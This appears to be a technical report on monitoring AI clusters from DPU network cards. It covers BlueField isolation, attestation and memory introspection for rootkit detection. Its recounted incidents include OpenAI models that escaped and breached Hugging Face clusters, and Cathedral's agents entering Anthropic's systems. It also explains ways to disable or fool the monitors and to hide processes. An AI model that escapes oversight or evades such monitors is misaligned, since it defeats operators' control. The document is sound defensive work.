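# Detecting intruders in AI training and inference clusters from outside the host: DPU-based monitoring and its limits

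## AI clusters, their attackers and the places a monitor can sit

DPU-based monitoring is a way to look for intruders on a server without installing security software there. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. Software on the card can read parts of the server's memory and inspect the traffic that passes through the card. The method is appealing mainly because taking over the server does not by itself give an intruder control of the card.

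AI clusters are an obvious place to use DPU-based monitoring. An AI cluster is a large group of servers on which a company trains AI models or runs trained ones for its users (inference). The servers hold files worth stealing, and their computing time is so expensive that operators are often reluctant to let security software use any of it. NVIDIA makes the chips used in many of these clusters and also sells BlueField, the best-documented DPU. Much of the public writing about DPU-based monitoring therefore comes from the company that sells the hardware for it.

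### One server and its networks

The host is the server being monitored. In an AI cluster, a host usually has one or two ordinary processors (CPUs), four or eight GPUs, main memory, local drives and several network cards. The CPUs run the operating system, fetch data and start programs. The GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once, do the arithmetic for training and inference and have their own memory. A running model is stored mostly in GPU memory, while the record of which programs are running is in main memory, so access to one does not automatically give a monitor access to the other. Each host also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administrators use to turn the host on or off, update it and repair it, even when its operating system is down.

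Several networks meet at the host. Short direct links connect the GPUs within one server or rack. A back-end network connects GPUs in different servers, because training a large model splits the work over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results. The front-end network carries users' requests, engineers' logins, software downloads and anything bound for the internet. Storage traffic (training data, finished models and the checkpoints saved during training) may share the front-end network or have its own. A management network connects to the BMCs and switches, and careful operators keep it separate from the other networks.

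A DPU can inspect traffic only on the networks it connects to. Commonly it handles the front-end and storage connections while simpler cards carry the GPU-to-GPU traffic, so it cannot inspect the back-end network. NVIDIA's 2026 post *Advancing AI Infrastructure for Agentic AI with NVIDIA DOCA In-Silicon Security* describes wider coverage on its newest platform, Vera Rubin, with a BlueField-4 in every compute and storage system and firewalls on the card for both front-end and back-end traffic. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) reports a similar account from an interview with Gilad Shainer, a senior vice president at NVIDIA, who said the card works "out of band", on a path separate from the work it monitors, and collects data from both memory and storage. These are sales descriptions of the latest generation, and a cluster built earlier or from other parts may have DPUs in only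 some of its machines or in none.

### What runs on a host

The kernel, the core of the operating system, manages processes, memory and devices. Every other program on the host depends on it for information about the machine, so an intruder who controls the kernel can hide a program from the tools that list programs, including security tools.

Operators usually isolate the programs on a host from one another. A hypervisor is software that runs below the operating system and divides one machine into several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. A container is lighter. It packages a program with the libraries it needs but shares the host's kernel with other containers. An attacker who escapes from a container can therefore reach the shared kernel directly, whereas one who takes over a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor. Some AI clusters run containers directly on the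 hardware, so they have no hypervisor in which to place a monitor. A scheduler, such as Kubernetes or Ray, assigns jobs to the cluster's hosts, and anyone with full rights on it can start a program on almost any of them.

Network cards and drives use direct memory access (DMA) to read or write host memory without involving the host's processors. A DPU can use the same mechanism to read memory for signs of an intruder. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one machine read or write another's memory over a network, bypassing the other machine's operating system. Back-end networks rely on RDMA for its speed, but it leaves security software on the host with little record of what data moved. The IOMMU is the hardware that decides which parts of host memory a device may access. The host's kernel normally sets the IOMMU's rules, which is a problem for a monitor that has to keep working after the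 kernel is compromised.

### What attackers want and how they get in

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, get the most attention as a target. Anyone with a full copy can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Attackers also want training data and users' conversations, and many just want the GPUs. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports a rental price of $3 to $4 an hour for a single NVIDIA A100, now an old GPU, and attackers can use a hijacked cluster to mine cryptocurrency at its owner's expense. An attacker may instead tamper with the training data, a checkpoint or the serving software to change what the model tells people who have no reason to suspect it.

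The simplest way in is a stolen password or access token, which lets an intruder log in as a legitimate user. Cluster software with weak access controls may not require a token. Attackers can also use malicious downloads, because AI developers routinely download models, datasets and code written by strangers. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes one example, which used OpenAI's name on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. Insiders already have access. On rented hardware, the attacker may be a paying customer on the same host. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, describes a critical flaw that such a customer could exploit, which the security firm Wiz disclosed in 2025. It let a program escape its container through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers the use of GPUs.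 Kerravala considers such a flaw a risk to the whole industry because so many AI workloads depend on the toolkit. Firmware, the software stored inside a device such as a BMC or a network card, is harder to compromise, but an intruder who succeeds can keep access even after a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

Some intruders are now AI agents, meaning AI models that act through tools, credentials and services. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) recounts two reports by Anthropic. In November 2025, the company reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations. In July 2026, it reported that its own models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during testing.

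### RAND's security levels

A common yardstick for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, an American research institute. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author, outlines it in a summary of the same title. The RAND report lists 38 attack vectors and sorts attackers by capacity, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. It estimates how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

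A security level describes the attacker that a whole system can withstand. *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI site about protecting data centres and weights, describes SL1 as defence against amateurs, SL3 as defence against crime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as defence against a state that has made the developer a priority target. No single product can reach a level by itself, and DPU-based monitoring would be one control among many. A monitor in the cluster cannot protect weights stored on researchers' own machines, such as laptops. The speaker says developers sometimes still store weights this way, though the practice is likely to become less common.

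In July 2026, RAND extended the framework with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories and describes five cumulative levels of protection. This knowledge is scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND still considers the problem tractable, and thinks most leading developers might already follow the practices that the lower levels require. Monitoring hosts can help protect the knowledge that is in files and running code.

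### Three intrusions

Ray, the scheduler mentioned above, accepts jobs without a password. Its maintainers dispute that this is a flaw because they intend Ray only for tightly controlled networks, but many users run it elsewhere. Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo Security put the number of Ray servers open to the internet in November 2025 at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of their first investigation, published in March 2024. Some of these servers were decoys, and the others were not necessarily compromised. Attackers who did enter clusters submitted jobs as any user would, used Ray's scheduling to spread their program to every machine, and mined cryptocurrency. They also opened reverse shells, which are connections that a compromised machine makes outward to give an attacker a command line. One stayed open for 22 hours.

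The disguises matter most for anyone designing a monitor. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the attackers limited processor use to about 60%, renamed their programs to look like parts of the kernel, and encrypted the mining traffic to resemble ordinary web browsing. In one case, 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use while Ray's dashboard showed GPU utilisation of 0%, so an operator who relied on the dashboard had no reason to look further. Oligo sells software that watches running programs, so it benefits from the story, but the details come from job histories and the attackers' own scripts.

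Hugging Face suffered a more ambitious intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing code to run commands on a worker machine. The intruder then gained control of the underlying host, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the intruder gained administrator rights on multiple clusters in under 13 hours. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and verified that its published packages were clean. It was still checking for effects on customers' data when it made the disclosure.

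The intruder was a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Detection partly worked at Hugging Face, which used a language model to sort its security records and found the intrusion from several signals taken together. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI did worse, and another source of alerts, from a DPU or anywhere else, would not have fixed its failures. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs weeks earlier. By Willison's timeline, it recognised the Hugging Face breach as its own incident only on July 20, four days after the public disclosure, when it asked Hugging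 Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

In the third case, the startup Cathedral announced in October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT, and Cathedral said they reached pay details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but told reporters that the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Chowdhary describes the severity as still in dispute. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up, and that Anthropic's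 monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. No one has said that the agents reached a training cluster, and a DPU in every GPU server would probably have recorded none of this activity, because the agents got in through third-party business software.

None of the three cases above is a known theft of a leading developer's weights, so the following example is invented. Most of its early steps have precedents in those cases.

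### From a stolen token to the weights

Suppose a company serves its own model from a cluster of several hundred hosts. The weights take up a terabyte of shared storage, and each inference host loads a copy when it starts. Malware on an engineer's laptop copies an access token, a string of characters that proves the engineer's identity to the scheduler.

The attacker logs in with the token and submits a job that looks like routine data preparation. The scheduler starts it in a container on host A, where it opens a reverse shell to a rented machine. The attacker escapes the container through a flaw in the container software and gains control of the host's kernel. The attacker then searches host A and finds a credential for host B, an inference machine with permission to read the weights. The attacker logs in to B, reads the weight files from storage, encrypts them in pieces and starts sending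 them to a rented cloud account.

A monitor can watch for intruders from five places in the cluster. A host agent, security software installed on the host, receives events from the kernel as they happen. A hypervisor can inspect the virtual machines running on it. A DPU on the network card reads the host's memory and network traffic. A switch, which passes traffic between machines, can record how much data each machine sent to each of the others, but not which program sent it. The storage system can log which account read which file.

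| Step | Host agent | Hypervisor, if present | DPU | Switch | Storage system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Login to the scheduler | Nothing on A or B | Nothing on A or B | Nothing on A or B | Connection from an unfamiliar address | Nothing |
| 2. Job and reverse shell on A | New shell, at once | Shell in the virtual machine's memory | Shell in host memory, if it is still running at the next reading; outbound connection | Outbound connection | Nothing |
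| 3. Escape from the container | The escape, if the host agent survives it | Changes to the virtual machine's kernel | Traces left in kernel memory | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4. Theft of a credential on A | A program opening a file it does not normally use | Little | Little | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5. Login to B | New session on B | New process on B | Unusual traffic from A to B; new process on B | Unusual traffic from A to B | Nothing |
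| 6. Reading the weights | Unfamiliar program reading the files | Volume of storage requests | Storage requests that pass through the card | Volume of data from storage | A full read of the weights at an odd time |
| 7. Copying the weights out | Program sending the data | Volume of outbound traffic | Volume and destination; possibly the program | Volume and destination | Nothing |

The host agent has the fullest column, but it loses much of its value on host A at step 3, when the attacker gains control of the kernel that supplies its information. The attacker can then stop the agent or feed it false information. The agent on host B remains reliable until the attacker does the same there. The DPU's column has more gaps, and its memory entries depend on timing, since a program that starts and finishes between two readings may leave nothing to find. But its entries from step 3 onward do not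 depend on the host agent still working.

Step 4 is the hardest to detect from outside the host, because reading a small file already on the host takes an instant and sends nothing over any network. Step 1 is also hard to detect, since the best evidence is in the scheduler's login records, which are not kept on the hosts. Steps 6 and 7 are the easiest to detect because a terabyte of data has to cross several devices that the attacker does not control, although a patient attacker can spread the copying over weeks.

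Small changes to the story affect where the evidence appears. If the attacker copies the weights from B to another captured host over the back-end network by RDMA, a DPU that serves only the front-end has no record of that transfer, and the copy leaves the cluster from a machine that has no reason to hold the weights. If the stolen token instead belongs to an engineer whose job includes reading the weights, the attacker can skip steps 3 to 5 because they need no flaw to exploit and no second credential. Every program involved is approved, and only the amount of data, its destination and the hour distinguish the theft from the engineer's ordinary work.

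## How a DPU is kept separate from the server it watches

In the hypothetical theft above, the DPU was useful only because the attacker controlled host A but not the DPU. This separation depends on how the operator configures the DPU, and NVIDIA's default setting provides only part of it.

### A second computer on the network card

The BlueField-3 card in NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) has 16 Arm processor cores, 32 gigabytes of its own memory and two 200-gigabit network ports. It connects to the host through PCI Express, as GPUs and drives do. The Arm cores run their own operating system, normally NVIDIA's version of Ubuntu Linux, and customers can add other Linux programs. An intruder with full rights on the host has no account on the card's operating system.

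The card also contains the network adapter and a hardware switch that moves packets between the host and the network. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes two routes for these packets. On the slow path, packets pass through the Arm cores, where software decides what to do with them. The software can then give the switch a rule for the rest of the connection, so later packets take a fast path that bypasses the cores. A program on the cores may therefore handle only the first packet of a long transfer. At startup, the card blocks the host's network traffic until the software is ready and the rules are in place.

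A BlueField DPU has its own baseboard management controller (BMC), separate from the host's. On BlueField-3, the BMC and the Arm system share a one-gigabit management port, through which administrators can install, restart and repair the card's software without going through the host. The DPU and the host still share a chassis and a power supply, and the installation steps in NVIDIA's guide end with power-cycling the host. Anyone who can cut the host's power can probably shut down the monitor too, although an operator should notice that the card has stopped reporting.

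### Operating modes

In NIC mode, the Arm cores of a BlueField-3 are inactive, so the card works as an ordinary network adapter and cannot run a monitor. NVIDIA ships its SuperNIC models in this mode, so a cluster can have many BlueField cards and still have no DPU-based monitoring.

Cards sold as DPUs default to DPU mode, in which the Arm cores are active and control the network hardware. NVIDIA still classifies the host as trusted in this mode, and by default a host administrator can switch the card to NIC mode with one command and a reset. An intruder with administrator rights on the host could do the same, which would shut down the Arm cores that run the monitor.

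Zero Trust mode, also called restricted mode, is DPU mode with the host locked out of the card's management. NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the manual for the tool that sets the restrictions, lists what the host loses: ownership of the network port, the hardware counters, a debugging tracer, the ability to replace firmware, and RShim. RShim matters most because it is a channel from the host into the card's processors, which administrators commonly use to load a new operating system onto the card. Closing RShim takes a power cycle, so it can stay open after the administrator has run the command. Operators can also set the restrictions one by one, so a card said to be in Zero Trust mode may not have all of them on.

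NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about who can lift the restrictions. According to the tool's manual, this can be done only from the Arm cores. *Modes of Operation* also gives a command that works through the card's BMC, although a summary table on the same page marks that option as unavailable by default. An operator should assume that anyone with the BMC password can lift the restrictions.

### The chain of trust

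Restricting the host is of little use if the card is already running an attacker's software. To guard against that, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the chip holds startup code that nobody can change and, in fuses, the hash of a public key (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes). The startup code checks the key against that hash, then uses the key to check the first software it loads. This anchors every later check in hardware, but it also means the operator has to trust the owner of the matching private key.

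NVIDIA signs the DPU's firmware. A valid signature proves that the firmware came from the holder of NVIDIA's signing key and hasn't been altered since, but not that it is free of flaws. An old release with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so the DPU also keeps rollback counters, which it can use to refuse outdated versions.

During a verified boot, each piece of software checks the next before handing over control, and the card halts or enters a special state if a check fails. UEFI Secure Boot, an industry standard, extends these checks to the card's operating system. NVIDIA's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)* describes it as rejecting code that is unsigned or has a bad signature, and the supplied Ubuntu comes with it enabled. It protects the kernel and the software that loads it, but not ordinary programs that Linux starts later, including a monitor. Anyone who has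 the BMC password can also turn UEFI Secure Boot off remotely with a command that NVIDIA documents.

All of these checks happen on the card, so an administrator elsewhere relies on attestation for some proof that they took place. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes the procedure. A remote checker logs in to the card's BMC and sends a random 32-byte number with a request for measurements, which are mostly hashes of firmware and settings. The card returns the signed measurements. The checker verifies the signature against the card's certificates and compares the measurements with expected values. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot replay an old, clean answer.

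The signing key is tied to the particular card and to the firmware it loaded. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a certificate that the factory stores in write-protected memory and two more that the card generates at each boot. One of those two contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The private key for the last certificate signs the measurements.

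NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists eleven attestation measurements, and NVIDIA's reference file includes five of them: the firmware version, the hashes of three pieces of firmware and the device's identity. The other six, which cover rollback counters and security settings, are specific to each card, so an operator who wants to check them has to record them while the card is in a known good state. The list does not specify which settings go into the hashes, so a match does not clearly prove that the host is restricted.

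More importantly for monitoring, none of the eleven items covers the card's Linux system or the monitoring container, so a card with an altered monitor, or no monitor at all, could pass attestation. The firmware hashes would also stay the same if an intruder exploited a running program on the card. Attestation is still useful because malicious firmware would be very hard to find any other way.

### NVIDIA's zero-trust deployment

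The last step is installing the monitor. NVIDIA's guide uses two hosts, each with a BlueField-3 card, and a third machine that runs the management software, NVIDIA's DOCA Platform Framework. The framework loads an operating system onto each card through the card's BMC, adds the cards to their own Kubernetes cluster and starts containers on them. One container routes the host's traffic, and another runs DOCA Argus, NVIDIA's service for monitoring a host through its memory. To test the setup on a host, NVIDIA ran a harmless command that did nothing for 100 seconds, then found the process in the log on the card.

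A successful test shows that the monitor works at that moment, but not that the container holds the code the operator intended. The guide specifies Argus by version label, and whoever controls the software registry can usually attach an existing label to different contents. Selecting the container by its hash would prevent this substitution.

Argus's container must also run in privileged mode to read all of the host's memory, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*. A privileged container has nearly the same rights as the card's administrator, so the usual barriers between a container and the system under it offer little protection. Argus interprets data that an attacker on the host may have written, and a serious bug in the code that does this could give the attacker control of the card. Researchers have already found weaknesses in DPUs.

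Argus needs nothing installed on the host, as NVIDIA claims, but it does need the cooperation of the host's administrator, who might later withdraw it. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* states that Argus works "without any configuration needed" and with no active part for the host, yet it also tells the administrator to edit the host's boot settings and restart it. The edit puts the IOMMU into passthrough, a setting that lets devices use physical memory addresses directly. The guide requires passthrough for virtual machines and accepts either passthrough or no IOMMU for a host without them.

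The guide's method for confirming that the host is locked out is to run several tools on the host itself. The main one should print "RESTRICTED", which NVIDIA calls "the most definitive confirmation". This is a reasonable check on a newly installed host, but an intruder on a compromised host can make the tool print anything. It is much better to run the same tool on the card's Arm cores, where it can also report the restrictions. The check is worth making because the 2026 card template lacks a line selecting zero-trust mode, which the template in NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025) includes.

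The weakest part of the example is how it handles passwords. Both the BMC and the card's Linux system start with published default passwords, which the guide tells administrators to change. It then requires the same BMC password for every card the framework manages, and keeps that password in a settings file. The network settings give a host an address on the same management network as the cards, and one listing shows an administrator logging in to a card from the host's command line. The example describes a small laboratory, and the command line may be mislabelled. In a real cluster, an intruder on a host with that connection could try passwords on the card that is supposed to be monitoring the host.

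### Other vendors' cards

Amazon builds its Nitro cards for its own cloud and does not let customers program them. The cards handle networking and storage for rented servers, including servers that a customer rents whole. Amazon says its staff cannot log in to these servers or read customers' memory. A service like Argus would be hard to reconcile with that claim. For customers who want to monitor running programs, Amazon sells host agents.

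AMD sells Pensando DPUs to cloud companies and other businesses. Intel developed its first infrastructure processor of this kind with Google, which uses it in its cloud. Buyers of either can program how the hardware handles packets, and both have Arm cores for other software. Some Pensando chips are inside network switches, where they have no link to a host's memory.

| Card | Who controls it | Who may program it | Inspection of host memory |
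|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA BlueField | The server's operator, once the host is restricted | The operator | Yes, with Argus |
| Amazon Nitro | Amazon | Amazon | Not offered to customers |
| AMD Pensando | The company that buys and runs it | The buyer, with AMD's tools | No widely known product |
| Intel infrastructure processor | The cloud or data-centre operator | The operator, with Intel's tools | No widely known product |

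All of these cards protect the operator's network from a compromised host. Of the four vendors, only NVIDIA has a well-documented product that also reads the host's memory for signs of an intruder. Network cards of every make use DMA, so the basic hardware is probably not the obstacle for the others. A vendor also needs software that can interpret a host's memory and customers willing to have it read.

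### Trusting someone other than the host

An operator who stops trusting the host has to trust NVIDIA instead. NVIDIA vouches for the identity of each card and supplies the reference values for checking it. Customers can write their own checking software, and the card has room for their own certificates, but the attestation command on the BMC supports only NVIDIA's certificates. If someone stole NVIDIA's signing keys, or forced the company to misuse them, malicious firmware could pass every step in the chain. Few attackers could manage that, but the states that RAND places at its highest security level might.

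An attacker is much more likely to steal the management credentials. Whoever has the BMC password can reinstall the card, turn off UEFI Secure Boot and probably lift the restrictions on the host. If all the cards share a password, a single theft exposes the monitoring of the whole cluster. The engineer's laptop in the invented theft held a token for the scheduler. If it had also held the BMC password and a way into the management network, the attacker could have disabled the DPUs first. Since version 4.15.0 of the card's software, upgrading the BMC's firmware no longer requires credentials in clear text, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*. More importantly, the people and machines that administer the hosts should not also hold the credentials for the cards.

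A tenant who rents a whole server has full rights on the host, which zero-trust mode treats as a possible attacker. The card protects the cloud operator and its other customers from the tenant, and the operator decides whether it also protects the tenant. The tenant cannot install a monitor on the card and receives Argus's alerts only if the operator passes them on. The tenant also needs a BMC login to run the attestation procedure, and the operator has good reason to refuse one.

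The monitor may also expose the tenant to more risk than it removes. A card that can read all of the host's memory can read the tenant's encryption keys, users' conversations and any part of a model that passes through main memory. A cloud operator has physical possession of the server and could attack it in other ways, but a memory-reading service makes this access routine and extends it to anyone who takes over the card. A tenant that rents a whole server has some leverage, because the tenant sets the kernel's boot options and can leave the IOMMU's protection on. In practice, memory monitoring on such a server therefore needs the tenant's agreement, and a tenant with valuable weights should ask to receive the alerts and attestation results before agreeing.

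## Reading a server's memory from the DPU

Once the host can no longer interfere with its DPU, the DPU can use DMA to read the host's memory. The kernel keeps its records there, including an entry for every process, loaded driver and open network connection. Memory introspection means reconstructing what a system is doing by reading such records from outside. The DPU can fetch the bytes fairly easily, but most of the work is in interpreting them, because the DPU gets no help from the host's kernel and could not trust it anyway.

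### From hypervisors to network cards

The method began in 2003, when Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum proposed inspecting a virtual machine from the hypervisor underneath it, out of reach of an intruder who controls the virtual machine's kernel. LibVMI, an open-source library, later became the usual tool for this. The approach needs a hypervisor, which some AI clusters do not have, and the operator has to trust that hypervisor. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Direct Memory Introspection*, point out that hypervisors contain millions of lines of code and that people keep finding flaws in them. Hypervisors also use processor time that a cloud company could otherwise sell.

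Other researchers moved the monitor to separate hardware. Copilot (2004) was a small computer on a plug-in board that read the server's memory over the expansion bus. Vigilare (2012) and KI-Mon (2013) used a special module that monitored memory-bus traffic, so it could detect a change to the kernel as it happened. Ordinary servers did not have such modules, and few data-centre operators were likely to add one to every machine for security alone.

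Servers already needed network cards, which already used DMA. An early post by NVIDIA describes running Volatility, an open-source tool for analysing memory, on a BlueField card's Arm cores. Volatility normally works on a complete copy of memory, but NVIDIA's team changed it to fetch only the parts needed for a particular question, such as which processes are running. Fetching selectively matters more on an AI host than on the machines in the post, because an AI host has more memory. At the 32 gigabytes per second that NVIDIA gives for a 16-lane card, copying 64 gigabytes takes two seconds. Copying the two terabytes of main memory in a large GPU server would take over a minute, and the first pages would be out of date long before the last arrived.

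NVIDIA turned the idea into a library called App Shield, which already appeared in the documentation for version 1.2 of DOCA, its software toolkit for BlueField. Liu and colleagues showed that ordinary network cards could also read a server's memory.

The latest work, *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), returns to virtual machines. It inspects confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the hypervisor and devices cannot read it. The monitor runs in a trusted layer of firmware below the virtual machine. A DPU is a device, so the encryption would prevent it from taking RealmEye's place, but it could interpret an ordinary host's memory in much the same way.

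### Preparing for a particular kernel

Researchers call the difference between raw bytes and their meaning the semantic gap. Four consecutive bytes with the values 44, 3, 0 and 0 might be the process ID 812 (44 + 3 × 256), part of a picture or half of an address. Monitoring software can tell which only from their position in a known record, and the layout of Linux's records varies between versions as developers add and remove fields. Some researchers have tried to automate the interpretation. NVIDIA's simpler method uses debugging symbols, the files that list a kernel's named variables and the layout of its records.

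NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield* describes a script that an administrator runs on the host to produce the files the card needs.

| File | Contents | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol map | The kernel's version and the layout of its records | After a kernel update or the installation of a kernel module |
| Memory regions | The physical addresses that hold ordinary memory | After hardware or driver changes that alter the memory map |
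| Starting addresses (optional, Linux only) | Where to find the kernel's page tables and its first process record | After every restart |

The file of memory regions lets the card avoid addresses that belong to devices, where a read could have side effects. The starting addresses change because Linux loads its kernel at a random place in memory at each restart to make attacks harder. App Shield can work without the file of starting addresses but takes longer to start.

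NVIDIA calls App Shield transparent to the host, which has to provide only these files. On a Linux host, the administrator also has to install the kernel's debugging package, though it isn't security software and does nothing while the host works. More seriously, the card relies on the host for the information it uses to interpret the host's memory. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to generate the files at "time 0", while the host is still safe. But an intruder who is present during a later kernel update could supply a false symbol map. Generating the map on a clean machine with the same kernel and modules would be safer.

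The starting addresses differ from host to host, so a clean machine cannot supply them. On Arm processors, Qu and colleagues work them out by reading a processor register that contains the address of a particular kernel table, which is always the same distance from the start of the kernel's code. A DPU cannot read the host's processor registers, so it has to get the addresses from the host or find them by searching memory.

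### Translating addresses and following pointers

The kernel's records refer to one another by virtual address, but a card that reads memory by DMA normally needs physical addresses. For much of the kernel's memory, the two differ by a fixed amount, so the card can translate with one subtraction. For other areas, including kernel modules, it has to use the page tables, which record the physical location of each page of virtual memory.

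The address 0xffffffffc0a01234, for example, is in the range where Linux puts kernel modules. Its last 48 bits split into four nine-bit numbers (511, 511, 5 and 1) and a 12-bit remainder (564). The card reads entry 511 of the top page table, which gives the physical address of another table. It reads entry 511 there, entry 5 in the next table and entry 1 in the last, which gives the physical address of a four-kilobyte page. The data starts 564 bytes into that page. The card must make these four reads before it can read the data, although it can cache the results for nearby addresses. For a virtual machine, it must also translate the machine's "physical" addresses into the host's real ones.

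Some newer servers use five levels of page tables, but BlueField supports only four. NVIDIA tells administrators to turn off the fifth level on such hosts and restart them. This should have little effect on an AI host, because four levels cover 256 terabytes of virtual memory.

Linux keeps a record called `task_struct` for each process and links these records in a circle. The first one, `init_task`, is at a known address. Each record has a field called `tasks`, which points to the `tasks` field of the next record rather than to that record's beginning. Suppose `tasks` is 1,000 bytes into each record and the process ID is 1,200 bytes in. If the pointer gives the address 51,000, the next record starts at 50,000 and its process ID is at 51,200. The card reads the process ID, the program's name and any other fields it needs, then follows the next pointer until it is back at `init_task`.

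This procedure can return wrong data without any sign of an error. If an update moves the process ID by eight bytes and the operator forgets to replace the symbol map, the card may read a neighbouring field and report its contents as a process ID. The procedure is also slow for the small amount of data it reads, because the card cannot request each record until it has read the previous one. The latency of each read therefore matters more than the card's bandwidth.

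### A process list in three lines

Liu and colleagues call their system RDMI, and they designed a small language for such searches. This query lists every process:

```
kgraph(init_task)
.traverse(tasks.next, &init_task.tasks, task_struct)
.values(pid)
```

The first line sets the starting point. The second follows the `tasks` pointers until they return to the start, and specifies that each structure it reaches is a `task_struct`. The third collects the process ID from each structure. The compiler looks up each field's position in a database for the kernel version. The published prototype covers only Linux 4.15. The same check took 225 lines of code with LibVMI.

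Small changes to the query retrieve other information. With an added step that reads each process's credentials, which are stored in a separate record, the query also returns the user and group the process runs as. An ID of zero means administrator rights, so a user's command line whose ID suddenly changes to zero is suspicious. Another query lists the regions of memory that each process uses. Real kernel threads have no user memory of their own, so a process that is named like one but has ordinary program memory is a disguised program. This check would have helped against the attackers in the Ray clusters, who renamed their programs to look like parts of the kernel.

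### Exposing a hidden process

Rootkits are programs that hide an intruder's presence, often from inside the kernel. Many of them falsify the information the kernel returns to other programs but don't change the kernel's own records. For example, `ps`, the standard command for listing processes, gets its information from the kernel through system calls. Diamorphine, a well-known Linux rootkit, replaces the function behind one of those calls with a version that leaves out chosen processes. The hidden processes stay in the kernel's list, so a monitor that reads the list directly will find them. Qu and colleagues used this method to detect Diamorphine's process hiding on a software model of an Arm processor.

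They argue that a hidden process stays in the list because it still has to run, but this is not true of every rootkit. An intruder who controls the kernel can remove a process from the list by making the records on either side point past it. A monitor that only follows the list would then miss the process, which still runs because Linux chooses what to run next from separate queues.

The remedy is to compare the list with another record that the kernel keeps for a different purpose. Linux also has a table for finding a process by its ID, which it uses when one program sends a signal to another. In this invented example, an intruder has hidden two processes on a host:

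| Process | `ps` on the host | Process list in memory | ID table in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 812, an inference server | Present | Present | Present |
| 4471, a cryptocurrency miner | Missing | Present | Present |
| 5120, a reverse shell | Missing | Missing | Present |

The intruder falsified the output of `ps` to hide the miner and removed the reverse shell from the process list. A DPU that reads only the list finds the miner but not the shell. If the DPU also reads the ID table, it finds the shell as process 5120, which is missing from the list. This mismatch strongly suggests that someone has tampered with the kernel.

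A process that starts or ends between the two readings produces the same disagreement as a hidden one, so the monitor should repeat the check before raising an alert. The ID table also contains the threads of each program, while the list has one entry per program, and a monitor that ignored this would mistake thousands of threads for hidden processes on a busy server. An intruder could remove the shell from the ID table too, but ordinary commands for controlling it would then stop working, and the scheduler's queues would still contain it whenever it was ready to run.

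Liu and colleagues also look for tampering that hides processes. One of their queries reads the address of the function that lists the contents of `/proc`, the directory from which `ps` gets its information, and checks that it falls within the kernel's own code, which occupies about 12.6 megabytes in their example. An address outside that range probably means that someone has replaced the function. They apply the same test to the functions that filter network packets, but legitimate firewall modules also sit outside the kernel's main code, so the query as written would probably raise false alarms on many Kubernetes hosts.

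### RDMI's design and speed

RDMI reads the host's memory over RDMA through a standard network card. While the host is starting up and still clean, RDMI sets up several RDMA connections and gives them access to physical memory. A programmable switch at the top of the rack then sends the read requests and examines the replies.

Such a switch handles packets very fast but cannot run ordinary programs. Each packet passes once through a fixed series of stages, and each stage can do only a little arithmetic. Liu and colleagues therefore build queries from five kinds of simple instruction: load data, move to a new address, save a position, restore a position, and choose what to do next. The process-list query uses eight instructions. The switch sends a request, and when the reply returns, it uses the connection number in the packet to determine where in the query to continue. Operators can add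 or change queries without interrupting traffic because they change only the switch's tables, not its main program. The compiler produces the new table entries in 10 to 38 milliseconds.

The researchers wrote 11 queries, which they call policies, and timed each on a server with 24 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory.

| What the query reads | Lines of query | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Function that lists `/proc` | 4 | 0.0155 ms |
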